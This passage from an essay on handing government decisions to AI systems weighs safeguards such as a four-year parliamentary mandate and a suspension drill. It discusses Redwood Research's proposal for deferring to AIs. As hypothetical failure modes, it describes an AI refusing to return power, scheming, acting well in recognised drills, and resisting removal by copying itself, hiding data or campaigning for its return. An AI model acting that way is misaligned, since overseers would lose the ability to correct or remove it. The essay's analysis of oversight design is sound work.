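These six conditions are demanding, but they all concern the AIs, and none requires the people being governed to have agreed. An AI could therefore meet all six and still have no legitimate authority over those people. He does expect a handoff to involve some deliberate decisions, though, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, and the public might have a say in those.

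He adds safeguards against people who might use AIs to seize power. Governments could hand over decisions only if the leading models from several companies agreed on a plan, while independent human and AI investigators checked for collusion. If the handoff came early, the law should also give people a way to take power back, which he compares to a constitutional convention.

That last safeguard seems to conflict with his argument that a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If people should not overrule the AI's decisions, it is unclear why they should be able to remove it. Both positions can hold if people are bad at improving particular decisions but can still judge, over several years, whether they want to keep living under them.

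He replies to the complaint that a handoff is irreversible by saying that human control may be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why it should be safer to start with humans in power and perhaps hand over to AIs later than to do the reverse. But one reason is that people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, whereas a superior AI that decided not to give power back could probably keep it.

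### Keeping people able to govern

A legal right to take power back is useless without people who can govern afterwards. A ministry can keep its building and job titles while its staff forget how to do the work. Reviewing an AI's vaccine plan is easier than drawing one up, finding the money and dealing with a supplier who fails to deliver. Officials who only review plans may sound competent for years after they have lost the ability to make their own. The better the AI performs, the less people will notice this loss, and the more the human staff will look like a waste of money.

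Zvi doubts that people can keep control of superintelligent AIs at all. He thinks the AI companies have no workable plan for it, and that every alternative to handing over control is at least as bad, except not building such systems. That may be right about companies and countries racing to build ever more powerful AI, but it is less convincing about a health ministry, which can accept choosing its vaccines a little more slowly than its neighbours do.

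Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a narrower handoff for when time is short. AIs would manage the most urgent dangers, especially those from other AIs, and would do nearly all the work of developing their own successors. Humans would still make the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would still accept correction from a group of people or from an institution that people ultimately ran, such as part of the American government.

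People would defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than the best human experts, to reduce the risk that the AIs have hidden aims. The hope is that AIs that start out good enough will make each new generation wiser and better aligned. The post tentatively gives such AIs more than a 90% chance of managing the risks after a good start, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But it mostly sets aside whether the first AIs are scheming, and it warns that deferring in a rush would be extremely risky.

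This plan is better than a general handoff because it leaves the largest questions open, but urgent decisions are hard to separate from decisions about values. The post mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries as one way AIs might gain time, and whether to sabotage another country is a question of values even when it is urgent. The post also says that people no longer have control under full deference. The AIs would then accept correction only because their training had made them willing to, and people would have no fallback if that training failed.

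### A four-year mandate and a test of removal

The vaccine and carbon tax system has a much smaller job, and nobody needs its answers within minutes. Parliament could give it authority for four years, under a separate law for each subject so that MPs could end one mandate and keep the other. The system would choose among vaccines that human regulators had approved, and parliament would set its budget and how much risk it should take for a better average result. For the tax, parliament would set the emissions target, a discount rate of 1% and a range of £60 to £110 a tonne, and the system would choose a rate within that range once a year. Nobody could alter the model during the term without a public vote in parliament, and courts would hear challenges from hospitals and firms.

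Both mandates would end after four years unless parliament renewed them by law. If they lapsed, ministers would go back to buying the vaccines, and the tax would stay at its last rate until parliament changed it. After two terms, people or another developer's system would have to take over. Throughout, a small committee of doctors and economists would publish its own vaccine choices and tax rate before seeing the system's. This would keep the members in practice and let the public compare their decisions with the system's.

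Under these terms the system would be a delegate, which is the weakest form of hard synthocracy. Firms would have a real duty to pay £87, and that duty would come from parliament's law.

But a law like this could remain in place long after parliament had lost the ability to enforce it. The best way to test whether parliament still has that ability is to remove the system temporarily. Once in each term, on a date an independent office drew by lot, officials would suspend the system for six months and the committee would take over its work. Both would have to manage without help from the system or its developer. Vaccines would still have to arrive and firms pay the tax. The system would fail the test if it did anything to protect its position, such as copying itself, hiding data or campaigning for its return.

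After the six-month suspension, the system should get its powers back only if parliament votes to restore them. A system that meant to resist permanent removal might still cooperate with a drill, just as a badly aligned model may behave well in a test it recognises. If parliament had not yet decided whether to restore its powers, the system could not safely assume that the suspension was only a drill. It might still expect to get them back if it always had before, so parliament would sometimes have to refuse to restore them.

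If the system's vaccine choices save 300 more lives a year than the committee's would, suspending it for six months every four years as a test would reduce the additional lives saved over that period from 1,200 to about 1,050. Parliament could reduce this loss by removing the system's authority but letting the committee read its advice, though the test would then reveal less about whether people could manage alone. Parliament could start by suspending the carbon tax mandate, which would do far less harm because six months at a slightly worse rate would hardly affect the climate. If the country could not manage without the system for even six months, the test would show that parliament had already lost the power to remove it.
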